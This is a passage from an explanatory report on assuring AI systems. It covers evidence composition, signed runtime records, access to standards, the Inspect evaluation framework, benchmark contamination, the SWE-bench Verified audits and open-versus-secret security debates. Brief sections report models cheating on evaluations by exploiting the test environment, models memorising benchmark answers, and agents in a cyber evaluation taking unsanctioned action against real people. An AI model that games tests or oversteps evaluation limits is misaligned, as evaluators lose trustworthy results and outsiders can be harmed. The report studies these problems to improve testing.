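Propagation rules apply when someone turns one artefact into another, such as a dataset into a model. Whether a dataset contains personal information is a yes-or-no question, but for a model trained on it, the question is how easily someone can extract what the model has memorised. Zhao therefore replaces the yes-or-no record with a score between 0 and 1, measured by attacking the model. Under this rule, the model needs a new test instead of a copy of the dataset's answer, and many real cases of pass-through also need a new test.

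Aggregation rules combine the scores of components that work side by side. Zhao suggests that if two models vote and have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, a conservative rule could give the pair the lower score, 0.6, though other formulas are possible.

The lower score isn't always a conservative estimate. Suppose three models each answer correctly on 60% of inputs, and the majority decides. All three might be right on the same 40% of inputs, while each is the only one right on a different 20%. The majority would then be right on only 40%. To rule this out, somebody has to test the models together to see whether they fail on the same inputs, because records about the separate models don't contain that information.

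Dependency rules make one property conditional on others. Zhao calls a question-answering system "truthful" only if its source data has a particular certificate and its search function finds the right documents often enough. This rule makes the checks necessary for truthfulness, but the sample deployment policy seems to treat them as sufficient. A system could find the right document in accurate data and still misquote it.

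Zhao built a prototype that automatically blocks a release when its records break a safety policy. This could help a vendor that updates its tool every week, because nobody can rewrite a safety case by hand at that pace. But the prototype tests only whether software can apply the rules, so the rules may still give the wrong answer for systems whose parts affect one another. For the recruitment tool, the framework would be most useful for spotting missing or outdated evidence. The hospital should still test the assembled system before trusting a combined score.

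### When the model changes without notice

Even well-combined evidence goes out of date when a supplier changes a component. ETSI's method starts a new assessment cycle after a model update, but this only works if the provider knows about the update. The developer of a hosted model could replace it, compress it to run more cheaply, or change the filters and instructions around it, all under the same name. The recruitment vendor has no copy of the model, so it can't recompute a hash to check for changes.

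The vendor can ask for a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of any change. It can also keep a set of old applications and resubmit them regularly. Imagine that an update changes the ranking of one application in every 100. If the vendor resubmits *n* randomly chosen applications, the chance of noticing at least one change is:

1 − 0.99^*n*

That comes to about 63% for 100 applications and 95% for 300. This assumes that the old version always gave the same answer to the same application. Many language models' answers vary a little from run to run. The vendor then has to measure this variation first and would need more tests to spot a small change.

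The vendor also can't tell from a change in the answers whether they got better or worse, so any difference should lead to a new bias and accuracy test. If the set contains few foreign qualifications, the vendor could easily miss an update that mostly affects them, so it should include more of these applications than their usual share.

Assurance evidence is easier to reuse for Xen than for AI models because Xen's maintainers support each release for five years, three with regular updates and two with security fixes only. An engineer can therefore certify a product against a release that will still be supported when the product ships. AI developers replace their leading models much faster. A vendor that can keep an older model for two years, perhaps by hosting an open-weight one itself, may get more use out of its evidence than one that always switches to the newest.

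### What a signed record proves

A signed record from the supplier's computers would give a downstream firm better evidence of which version ran. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format for such records. The security company OPAQUE originated the format, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026.

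According to the Linux Foundation (2026), a TRACE record links the computing environment, the software, the policies in force, the sensitivity labels on the data and the tools that an AI agent used. The hardware behind such a record usually measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key built into the processor, so a customer can check the signature without trusting the company that ran the software. The record stays with the task when the task moves from one cloud provider to another.

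If the vendor's provider issued such records and included the model file among the measured software, the vendor could compare today's record with the one from the day of the bias test. A match would be strong evidence that the same model is running. The record could also show that the software enforced a rule such as "applicants' files never leave this system".

A valid signature would not show that the tool ranks nurses fairly, because a biased model produces the same kind of record as an unbiased one. Someone has to choose the policies, and the hardware will certify that the software enforced them whether or not they are useful. If a clerk labels medical histories as public data, the signed record will still contain that wrong label. The record also can't cover what happens outside the system, such as a recruiter copying the list into an email.

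The signature's reliability also depends on the hardware. Researchers have extracted secret keys from protected processors, and an attacker with a stolen key could sign false records. A customer therefore has to check that the manufacturer still trusts the processor and its current software.

OPAQUE (2026) says that its technology lets organisations "independently prove, not simply trust" that an AI system operated according to policy. The claim is reasonable for policies that a computer can enforce, such as which files the software may open. It doesn't hold for a policy of treating applicants equally, which needs the kind of testing described above. OPAQUE joined Appia in July, so TRACE records could eventually serve as evidence for Appia's criteria, but a signed record alone wouldn't be enough for a criterion about fairness.

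The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE in its first ten weeks. Automated systems can download the same package many times, so this figure is a poor measure of how many firms use it. TRACE is ahead of Appia in one respect, because its specification and sample software are already public and outsiders can examine them for faults.

### Paying to read the standard

Users of a free framework may still have to buy other documents to apply it. The Appia Foundation warns that some of its specifications will refer to standards that other bodies publish on their own terms, and that a firm may need those standards to apply the specifications in full. ISO charges roughly 200 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001, its standard on managing AI within an organisation.

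This is a small expense for the vendor. Ten standards at that price would cost 2,000 francs, far less than the cost of the 100 person-days of joining work in the earlier example. The price is a bigger obstacle for a rejected applicant, a patients' group or a journalist who wants to know what a certificate covers.

Copyright may matter more than price. The owner of a free framework can't copy ISO's wording into its criteria without permission, so it has to paraphrase. If the paraphrase differs slightly from the original, two assessors may reach different results for the same tool.

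The EU's highest court has opened part of this material. In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled against the European Commission, which had refused to give four standards, mostly about toy safety, to two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org from the United States and Right to Know from Ireland. These were harmonised standards, meaning that the Commission had requested them and that a product following them is presumed to meet the corresponding EU law. The court held that these effects make the standards part of EU law, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them.

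The ruling is narrower than campaigners hoped. The court did not decide that harmonised standards lack copyright, so a right to read one doesn't obviously include a right to copy it into a free template. The ruling also doesn't cover international standards that no EU law relies on in this way. It should cover harmonised standards under the AI Act, but a framework that cites ISO/IEC 42001 on its own does not benefit.

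In late 2024, ISO and IEC asked the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision to release harmonised standards that incorporate their texts.

The standards bodies argue that sales pay for their work. Volunteers from companies and universities write much of the text, but somebody has to organise the committees, edit the drafts, and keep old standards up to date. If everyone could read the standards for free, the money would have to come from members or governments. This is a reasonable concern, especially for small national bodies that depend largely on sales.

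The evidence that free access destroys those sales is weaker. In 2023, an American appeals court ruled that Public.Resource.Org could post standards for non-commercial use once they had become part of the law. The court noted that, after years of such posting, the publishers had produced no economic analysis showing harm, and one publisher's sales had grown. Those standards covered fields such as construction and fuel testing, where professionals may pay for an official and current copy anyway, but a start-up that needs to read an AI standard only once might not pay if a free copy were available.

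ETSI gets most of its money from its members and gives away its standards, including TS 104 008, so free access is possible. But paying members can also help write a standard, which someone who only buys a copy can't do. Members in Xen's top tier, for example, appoint voting representatives to the safety committee. If AI standards bodies replaced sales with membership fees, the hospital could read the criteria for free but might have less influence over them than the vendor.

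## Running shared tests and keeping them valid

Testing whether the appointment assistant meets a criterion requires scripted conversations and software that runs them and marks the assistant's replies. The software still works just as well after many vendors have read its code, but the conversations become less useful as a test once vendors have seen them.

### How Inspect runs a test

Inspect is an open-source program for testing AI models. JJ Allaire created it, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released it in May 2024. AISI now develops it with Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded. According to OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology, Inspect has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the software.

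AISI's *Inspect* documentation calls a test a task and divides it into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is usually a table with an input column and a target column. For the appointment assistant, one input might be "My chest has felt tight since this morning, can I come in on Thursday?" The target would be "stops booking and alerts a nurse".

The solver gets an answer for each input. The simplest solver sends the input to the model once and collects the reply. The hospital's assistant asks patients about dates and looks things up in a calendar, so its solver has to play the patient for several turns and give the assistant a dummy calendar.

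The scorer compares the result with the target. A simple rule is enough if the software can detect whether the assistant sent an alert. A second language model can grade what is harder to detect, such as whether the reply told the patient clearly what to do. In one of Inspect's standard scorers, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names another grader, so the hospital should always name one. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, also recommends that evaluators check an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

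The engineer then starts the test with one command that names the task and the model. Inspect works with more than 20 model providers, so she can run the same task on a rival's model by changing the model name. Each run produces a log. According to AISI's *Log Files*, it contains the model, settings, date, totals, and every question with its answer and score. If someone corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old score and records the editor's name and reason.

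This history helps trace honest corrections, but a log is an ordinary file that a dishonest vendor could rewrite directly. The hospital should also avoid retrying a stranger's log, because Inspect's retry command runs code that the log names. AISI tells users to retry only logs they trust.

Inspect can load the dataset from a file on the user's computer, so the hospitals can publish their solver and scorer without releasing the conversations.

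### Shared tests, the Playbook and who uses them

Inspect Evals, a companion project, contains more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and other skills. A small assessor can run any of them without writing code, but none will show whether this assistant recognises chest pain.

Serious testing also needs computers, security and record-keeping. In June 2026, AISI released its Engineering Playbook, which describes this infrastructure in five layers. Evaluate is the testing framework. Isolate provides sandboxes, closed environments where an AI agent can run code without reaching other systems. Connect sits between researchers and model providers, so that an organisation can audit its calls to models and control their cost. Run supplies the researcher's machine, data and computing power, and Scale hosts the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. The Playbook links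 to open-source code where it exists, but some parts have none, so an outsider can't copy the whole platform.

The hospital would need little beyond Evaluate and Connect. An assessor who tests hacking skills would depend heavily on Isolate, but good software doesn't guarantee isolation. An incident report summarised on AISI's *Blog* describes agents in a routine cyber evaluation taking sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

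Other evaluators use these tools. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, retired its own framework after a three-month trial and now builds all new evaluations on Inspect. METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect too. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has adopted the open-source sandbox tools. The log format is also reusable. Transluce's *Inspect* explains how to load Inspect logs into Docent, Transluce's analysis tool.

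Most of these reports come from AISI, though METR's account is in the words of one of its staff. Together they are strong evidence that independent teams can reuse the software, and Apollo's decision suggests that it saves work. They don't show that any particular test measures what its name suggests.

### What four other projects open and withhold

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022, and a foundation has maintained it as open-source software since 2023. It combines a checklist about a company's processes with technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness, mainly for predictive models such as those that score loan applications. A company runs it on its own data and decides whether to show anyone the report. The same foundation offers Moonshot, a tool for testing language models that combines benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with prompts designed to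 provoke bad behaviour. NAAIMES lists Moonshot and Inspect as software that comes with many public benchmarks installed.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, created AILuminate to grade how chatbots respond to prompts that invite harmful answers in twelve hazard categories. The US defence department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) publishes software mainly for testing systems that recognise objects in images. The software can, for example, simulate blur or a deliberate attack on the image.

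| Project | What it opens | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The software and more than 200 tests | AISI's more sensitive tests |
| AI Verify | The software and process checklist | The company's data, and its report unless it chooses to publish |
| Moonshot | The software and its installed benchmarks | Users' own questions and results |
| AILuminate | The hazard categories, the method, sample prompts and final grades | The official test prompts and the grader tuned for them |
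| JATIC | The software tools | Most military images, models and results |

Keeping the questions secret matters most for AILuminate, because it compares rival products and every company would like a better grade. A company that uses Moonshot only to find faults in its own chatbot would gain nothing by training on the questions. If it started quoting its score on the same test to customers, it would have an incentive to train on them.

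AISI has long made a similar division. In February 2024, techUK (2024), a British trade association, reported that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. AISI later opened its Inspect software but continued to withhold some tests.

### How a public test loses its value

Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it copied from the internet. If a test's questions and answers are online, a model may learn them during training without anyone intending it. This is called contamination, and it makes the score a poor guide to how the model handles new questions. A developer could also deliberately train a model on the questions, or on thousands of similar ones generated from them.

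A vendor can also tune its product to the scorer without memorising anything. Suppose the hospitals' scorer counts a handover whenever the reply contains the word "nurse". The vendor could add "You can also ask to speak to a nurse" to every reply and score 100%, even if the product still gives the man with chest pain an appointment next Thursday instead of handing him over to a nurse.

Choosing between versions has a milder effect, which occurs even if every vendor is honest. A vendor might have 20 versions of the assistant that would each handle 90% of messages correctly in the long run. If it tests them all on the same 500 questions and their errors are independent, the best score will average about 92.5% through luck alone. The vendor could then sincerely report an improvement that doesn't exist.

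Errors in a test's questions can lower scores, when a wrong answer key rejects good replies, or raise them, when a lax key accepts bad ones. As models improve, they get most of the sound questions right, so faulty questions cause a growing share of their remaining failures. The test then becomes least reliable on the questions that separate the leading models.

Finally, a model can cheat by exploiting the test or its environment to get the required result without doing the task. In a capture-the-flag exercise, it might find the hidden text in a file the evaluator left behind by mistake. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

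### The SWE-bench Verified case

SWE-bench Verified had both contamination and faulty questions, and its decline is unusually well documented. The original SWE-bench (2023) used real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. A model is given a bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes if its code satisfies two sets of hidden tests, one checking that the bug is fixed and the other that everything else still works.

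Many of the original problems were vague or had tests that rejected good answers. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three experts checking each one, and kept 500 as the Verified set. Developers widely quoted their scores on it when they released new models, and OpenAI used it to help track capabilities under its safety policy.

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the questions were responsible for the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

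The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

| Fault | Share of audited problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular solution | 35.5% | The tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug report never mentions |
| Tests check for unrequested work | 18.8% | The original fix solved three bugs, but the model receives a description of only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

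The 59.4% applies only to the problems the auditors chose, which were hard for o3. That amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or at least 16% of the full set of 500. If a model could pass those only by luck or memorization, its highest score without either would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. Much of the apparent slowdown in progress may have occurred because models had already solved most of the fair problems.

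OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the bug report didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software, a detail available in the public release notes.

To look for contamination, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answers and 15 turns to elicit details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem's wording for some problems. A separate AI judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the strongest examples that OpenAI published.

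This is convincing evidence that all three models were trained on part of the test. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score. The company stopped reporting results on the Verified set and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after a similar audit of the new test's 731 public tasks, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with a final human check flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

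The best score on those tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, the leading model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least 10% of the total. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix would pass, and the model may have guessed or remembered the answers to others.

OpenAI has an interest in how people measure its products, but anyone can check its examples because the problems and tests are public. Making them public exposed the test to contamination, but it also let outsiders see the test's flaws.

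### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest protection to add is a canary string, a unique piece of text that the owner puts in every published test file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. This works only if developers run the search, and it misses copies where someone has removed the string. OpenAI also suggests putting published test data behind a password.

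Holding back some test questions offers better protection. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that owners keep part of every benchmark private as a control and compare a model's scores on the public and private parts. The institute hasn't settled how much to withhold, but thinks it has to be a large proportion, because developers can use the released questions to generate similar training data. Withholding questions also means that outsiders can't learn from or criticise them.

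Held-out items also become less secret each time someone uses them. If the assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital has to send its questions there, and the vendor could save them. A contract can forbid this, but the hospital would struggle to tell whether the vendor had complied.

Rotation limits the damage by replacing some questions after each round, but writing good replacements takes a lot of work. If the hospitals replace 100 of their 500 conversations each year, and each new one takes three hours to write, review and try out, they will spend 300 hours a year on it. Rotation also makes it harder to compare years, because a fall from 90% to 85% could mean a worse assistant or harder questions. To help tell which, the owner can run the old version of the assistant on the new questions, or keep a small private set unchanged from year to year, though that set becomes the most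 exposed.

A secure test site keeps the test questions entirely hidden from the vendor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched one in July 2026, which its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes as a "sequestered testbed environment". Data providers give NIST a private dataset and a task. Model providers submit their models, and NIST runs them on the unseen data, then publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category of government information with restricted access.

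The scheme is still small. It started with results from one model and three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests, and warns against expecting current scores to carry over to new data and tasks. A hospital group could in time supply a dataset, but it would have to wait for a place in the scheme, and the vendor would have to hand over a working copy of its assistant.

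Many developers would hesitate to send a valuable model to a test owner. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation has to protect both sides' secrets, and explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to do it. Those methods could help when a vendor won't share its model and a test owner won't share its tests, but they would also add work that a small assessor may be unable to take on.

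Owners can also publish the method and keep only the questions private, as AILuminate does. For datasets too sensitive to publish, the Canadian institute suggests releasing a description of how the owner created and checked the questions, with summary information and perhaps invented examples. The hospitals could do the same, stating that 15% of their conversations involve chest pain, that 20% contain spelling mistakes, and that two nurses agreed on every target. A vendor would then know which skills to improve without seeing the test.

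None of these measures stops cheating, because a model can exploit a badly built environment even when every question is new. Evaluators have to read the records of what the model did, at least for a sample of successes and for any result that looks implausibly good. They should also decide beforehand whether a run in which the model cheated counts as a failure, since excluding such runs could make the model look more reliable than it is.

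Running enough questions costs money too. AISI has released an open tool, optstop, that stops a test once its estimates are precise or stable enough and directs the remaining effort to where uncertainty is still high. This makes a private test cheaper to run but does not remove the work of writing it.

### A gap between public and held-out scores

The following figures are illustrative. An assistant answers 90% of 500 public questions correctly, but only 78% of 200 held-out questions of equal difficulty. The gap is 12 points, and its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance, is:

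√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points

The 95% interval is therefore 12 ± 1.96 × 3.2, or about 6 to 18 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. To predict how the assistant will do on new questions of this kind, the hospital should use the 78% figure, which has a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 84%.

If memorisation explained the whole gap, the hospital could estimate how much the assistant had memorised. Let *c* be the share of public questions whose answers it knows by heart, and suppose it gets 78% of the rest right:

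*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.78 = 0.90, so *c* ≈ 0.55

The system would need to have memorized more than half of the public answers. That is plausible for a test that has been online for years but would be surprising for one published last week. In that case, the hospital should look harder for another cause.

Several explanations are possible. The vendor may have tuned its instructions on the public questions without training on them. The held-out answer key may contain more mistakes. Someone may have run the two parts with different settings, assistant versions, or graders. The held-out questions may be harder, perhaps because a different nurse wrote them later. The owner can largely avoid this last problem by writing all 700 questions first and choosing the 200 private ones at random.

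If it is too late for that, the hospital can test a reference model that finished training before the public questions appeared. Suppose this model scores 85% on the public part and 80% on the private part. It can't have memorised either part, so the private questions seem to be about five points harder, and only seven points of the original gap remain unexplained.

The correction is itself uncertain, however. If the hospital treats the two models' results as independent, the 95% interval for the remaining gap runs from about −2 to 16 points, so the hospital could no longer rule out chance. Both models answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question would probably give a narrower interval. A larger private set would also narrow it. With only 50 held-out questions, even the uncorrected interval would run from about 0 to 24 points.

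A gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the vendor cheated. A vendor that cheated may also show no gap if the private questions leaked too.

### Checking questions that nobody can see

A serious drawback of private questions is that outsiders can't check them. If the audited SWE-bench problems had been secret, a developer whose model failed because it hadn't guessed the name "get_annotation" would have seen a lower score without knowing why. The owner of a secret test could also make it easier for a favoured client, or quietly drop the questions that client got wrong.

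Independent auditors can read a random sample of the private questions. If they check 60 and find no faults, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the questions are faulty, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of 60 failed runs. This assumes that they recognise every fault in the sample, but at least 82 problems in SWE-bench Verified were faulty even though three experts had approved each one.

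Rotating questions also lets the owner publish the retired ones, so that outsiders can check last year's test while this year's stays secret. A vendor that failed unfairly would then find out, though perhaps too late to save the sale. For urgent disputes, the owner could show the vendor the few questions at issue and retire them right afterwards.

The owner can publish a cryptographic hash of the test file before the first run. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash to check that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results. The owner should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess the wording of a short question and use the hash to confirm it. Hashing takes little effort and reliably detects changes, but it doesn't show whether the questions are good.

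The remaining option is a custodian that neither sells nor buys AI systems. The Canadian institute thinks impartial third parties, including the government institutes in its network, are well suited to keeping private test sets and running them. A custodian can investigate complaints and prevent any one vendor from seeing the questions early. It also has to make sure whoever wrote the questions isn't training a model on them.

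Outsiders would still have to trust the custodian's competence, and a single custodian could repeat the same mistake in every test it runs. The hospitals could reduce that risk by having a second body independently mark a random half of the private questions, but more people would then see those questions.

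## Open or secret standards: what cryptography and security engineering show

If a custodian keeps the hospitals' test questions private, vendors can't study them, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes either. Cryptographers have argued about this trade-off since the 1880s, and security engineers later joined them. Their evidence comes from ciphers and software, and how far it applies to AI is a separate question.

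### Kerckhoffs: the system and the key

Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*, published in January 1883. Two of them together mean that the enemy may know the system but not the key. The famous second requirement is that the system must not demand secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands", in the translation given by Gantmann and Akhawe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.

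Kerckhoffs used "the system" to mean the tables, dictionaries and machines that officers carried. Many officers held copies of the same codebook, and any of them could lose one in battle. An army that loses a key can choose another the same day, but replacing every codebook takes far longer. Gantmann and Akhawe point out that people who quote Kerckhoffs's second requirement often forget that the key has to be replaceable. If a manufacturer builds one permanent key into a million devices, leaking that key does as much damage as losing a codebook.

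Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy has the plans, whether or not he does, but they don't have to publish them. An army can keep the plans secret as an extra obstacle, provided that its security doesn't depend on that secrecy. Kerckhoffs also limited his requirements to systems that many commanders use indefinitely and can't change at will. He thought that plenty of ingenious tricks would do for a few people exchanging letters for a short time.

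He did favour openness for another reason: officers who had never learned codebreaking would misuse even a good cipher. He wanted the French war ministry to accept only methods that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. The ministry's own record was poor. A coded dispatch once arrived while the official in charge of ciphers was away, so the minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try reading it without the key, and the son succeeded within a few hours.

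### Anderson: why openness might make no difference

In 2002, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally under standard assumptions about how testers find faults.

Suppose that fault *i* makes a random test fail with probability *ε*ᵢ. If the defenders fix every fault they find, the chance that this one is still there after *t* tests is about e^(−*ε*ᵢ*t*). The rate at which the next test fails is then:

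failure rate = Σ *ε*ᵢ e^(−*ε*ᵢ*t*)

With a single fault, this would fall very quickly. But a large system has many kinds of fault, and after the testers have removed the obvious ones, the rare ones remain. Anderson's appendix borrows an argument from statistical mechanics to show that, over the range that matters, the number of faults with a failure rate near *ε* is roughly proportional to 1/*ε*. Replacing the sum with an integral gives:

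failure rate ≈ ∫ *ε* × (*K*/*ε*) × e^(−*εt*) d*ε* = *K*/*t*

*K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. Doubling the amount of testing halves the failure rate, so the last improvements are slow and expensive.

Now suppose the vendor hides the source code, which makes faults *λ* times harder to find. If only the attackers face this obstacle, they succeed at a rate of *K*/(*λt*), and secrecy has helped by a factor of *λ*. But if the testers also worked without the source code, their *t* tests were worth only *t*/*λ*. The attackers' rate is then:

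(1/*λ*) × *K*/(*t*/*λ*) = *K*/*t*

The *λ* cancels out, so the rate is the same as for an open system. For example, suppose 10,000 hours of open testing leave a system in which an attacker needs 10,000 hours to find a hole. If the system is closed and *λ* = 5, the same testing is only as effective as 2,000 hours of open testing. An attacker with the source code would then find a hole in 2,000 hours, but one without it needs five times as long, which is again 10,000 hours.

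Anderson argues that a vendor gains little lasting advantage over attackers from letting only its own staff read the code, because outside users soon do most of the testing. Some illustrative figures suggest that how soon depends on *λ*, the factor by which lack of access to the code makes testing less effective. Fifty employees working 2,000 hours each do 100,000 hours of testing, while 20,000 outside users who spend ten hours a week on the product do 200,000 hours every week. With *λ* = 5, the outsiders match the employees' contribution in two and a half weeks. With *λ* = 100, they need almost a year, so the vendor keeps some advantage for a good part of the product's life.

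*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of Anderson's paper, lists the assumptions behind the equivalence: there are enough faults for statistics to work, the faults are independent and identically distributed, testers find them at random, and somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found. Anderson compares his result to a theorem that all well-behaved auctions raise the same money on average. Real auctions of mobile phone spectrum broke the theorem's conditions, so small differences in their rules led to huge differences in revenue. Engineers can similarly use Anderson's result to identify which conditions to check.

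Anderson's comparison of Windows and Linux shows how hard his model is to test. Each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year, but Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so more testing should have made it 10 to 20 times more reliable. Anderson infers that Linux compensated through better code or more effective testing. That may be right, but the model could fit almost any result if both code quality and testing effectiveness can be adjusted to match.

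### What upsets the balance

Anderson's two papers discuss many ways in which real systems depart from the ideal. The main ones are these.

| Departure from the ideal | Favours |
|---|---|
| Programmers take more care when outsiders will read their code | Open systems |
| Users of open products may report faults more often and more usefully | Open systems |
| Vendors stay quiet about faults until publicity forces them to act | Open systems |
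| Where many suppliers build one product, an obscure design helps each of them avoid blame | Open systems |
| After someone publishes a new kind of attack, attackers can quickly check source code for places to use it | Closed systems |
| Volunteers neglect dull components, where a determined attacker can concentrate | Closed systems |
| Better-equipped testers find more faults at first, and the vendor has to pay for the fixes | Closed systems |
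| Many faults share one cause, so attackers can search for them in bulk, but one tool may also stop them all | Either |
| Defenders leave the work to one another | Either |

Very rare faults give the attacker an advantage whether or not the system is open. In Anderson's extreme example, a system has a million faults, each of which would show up once in a billion hours. An attacker needs only one, and finds it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours removes roughly 1,000 faults, so there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the attacker's fault is among them.

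Public manuals can help outside reviewers find flaws only if they read them. By late 2000, the processors that banks use to protect cash machine PINs had been in use for about 20 years, and some manuals were available online, but few people outside the payment industry had taken an interest. Anderson writes that after researchers published the first attacks at that time, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

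### Swire: when disclosure helps

Computer security experts said that there is "no security through obscurity", while soldiers said that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, an American law professor and former White House privacy adviser, concluded in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004) that both slogans are often wrong.

His model is based on how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* names the four possible combinations. The examples in this table are illustrative.

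| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a street map | Open source: a cipher design under review |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the position of a minefield | Information sharing: a new flaw that many firms must fix |

The second part of the model explains why computers so often differ from minefields. A hidden defence works best against the first attack. Whether it keeps working depends on how well it stops that attack, how many more follow, how much attackers learn from each attempt, how freely they share what they learn, and how quickly defenders can change the defence. Swire rates these variables only as high or low, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out, so the model can't settle close cases.

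How long a defence stays secret depends on how many attempts attackers make, whether they share what they learn, and how often the defence changes. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of revealing a hidden defence, and attackers share what they learn. The chance that it stays secret through *n* attempts is 0.95^*n*, which is 95% after one attempt, 60% after ten and 0.6% after 100. If each attacker instead tries once and tells nobody, the hundredth has the same 5% chance of discovering it as the first. If the defenders can change the defence after every ten attempts, each new version has a 60% chance of staying secret until the next change.

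The number of attacks matters less if they are all the same. When a worm or a network of hijacked computers attacks a given target many times, the attempts typically all fail or all succeed (Lohn 2026, *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*). The 5% in the calculation above therefore applies only to attackers who vary their approach. Lohn models what would change if each attempt were different, or if attackers learned from earlier ones.

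In an exchange quoted in *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), the security researcher Dave Aitel argued that Swire had underestimated how easily attackers can repeat an attack on software, because an attacker with one copy of a program can run it as often as necessary. Swire replied that some programs run only on somebody else's computer, where the attacker may not have continuous access. Aitel's point is strong for software that people can buy and run themselves, but Swire's reply is better for a program on a guarded server, since the owner can count the attempts and block whoever is making them.

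Anderson and Swire describe different kinds of secrecy. In Anderson's model, hiding the design slows every search for flaws by the same factor, however long the search lasts. In Swire's, secrecy protects less as attackers learn the secret, and that protection may fail for every user at once. A designer who relies on secrecy needs to know which kind it is.

Companies may also keep information secret for competitive reasons. A later article by Swire treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as largely independent, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. Anderson gives the example of Microsoft, whose antitrust settlement required it to share information about its interfaces with competitors, except where disclosure might harm security. Microsoft then identified many more parts of its systems as relevant to security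 than anyone had previously thought.

### AES: a public competition

In 1997, NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a replacement for DES, the US government's ageing standard cipher. The need became obvious in July 1998, when a machine costing less than $250,000 found a 56-bit DES key in under three days.

Fifteen designs qualified as candidates for the new Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). NIST made them public and held three conferences at which the entrants and other cryptographers tried to break them. At the first, in August 1998, cryptographers found weaknesses in Deutsche Telekom's entry almost as soon as its designers presented it. NIST reduced the field to five in 1999 and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It became the official standard in November 2001.

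The cipher has held up well. In 2011, researchers found a way to recover a 128-bit key in about 2^126.1 steps, which is just under four times faster than trying every key but still far beyond any computer. The cipher's record fits Swire's model, because anyone can attack a cipher at home as often as they like and publish what they learn, so secrecy would have protected it poorly. It also fits Anderson's remark that hostile testers find more than testers on the vendor's payroll, since each team had a strong incentive to break its rivals' designs. Anderson's equations fit less well, because they require many faults, and a single serious fault can ruin a cipher.

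The competition happened before anyone depended on the winner, so rejecting a weak design caused little disruption. It also attracted many of the world's best codebreakers because almost everyone would use the winning cipher. A standard for an obscure device might receive no serious review, even if its owner published it in full.

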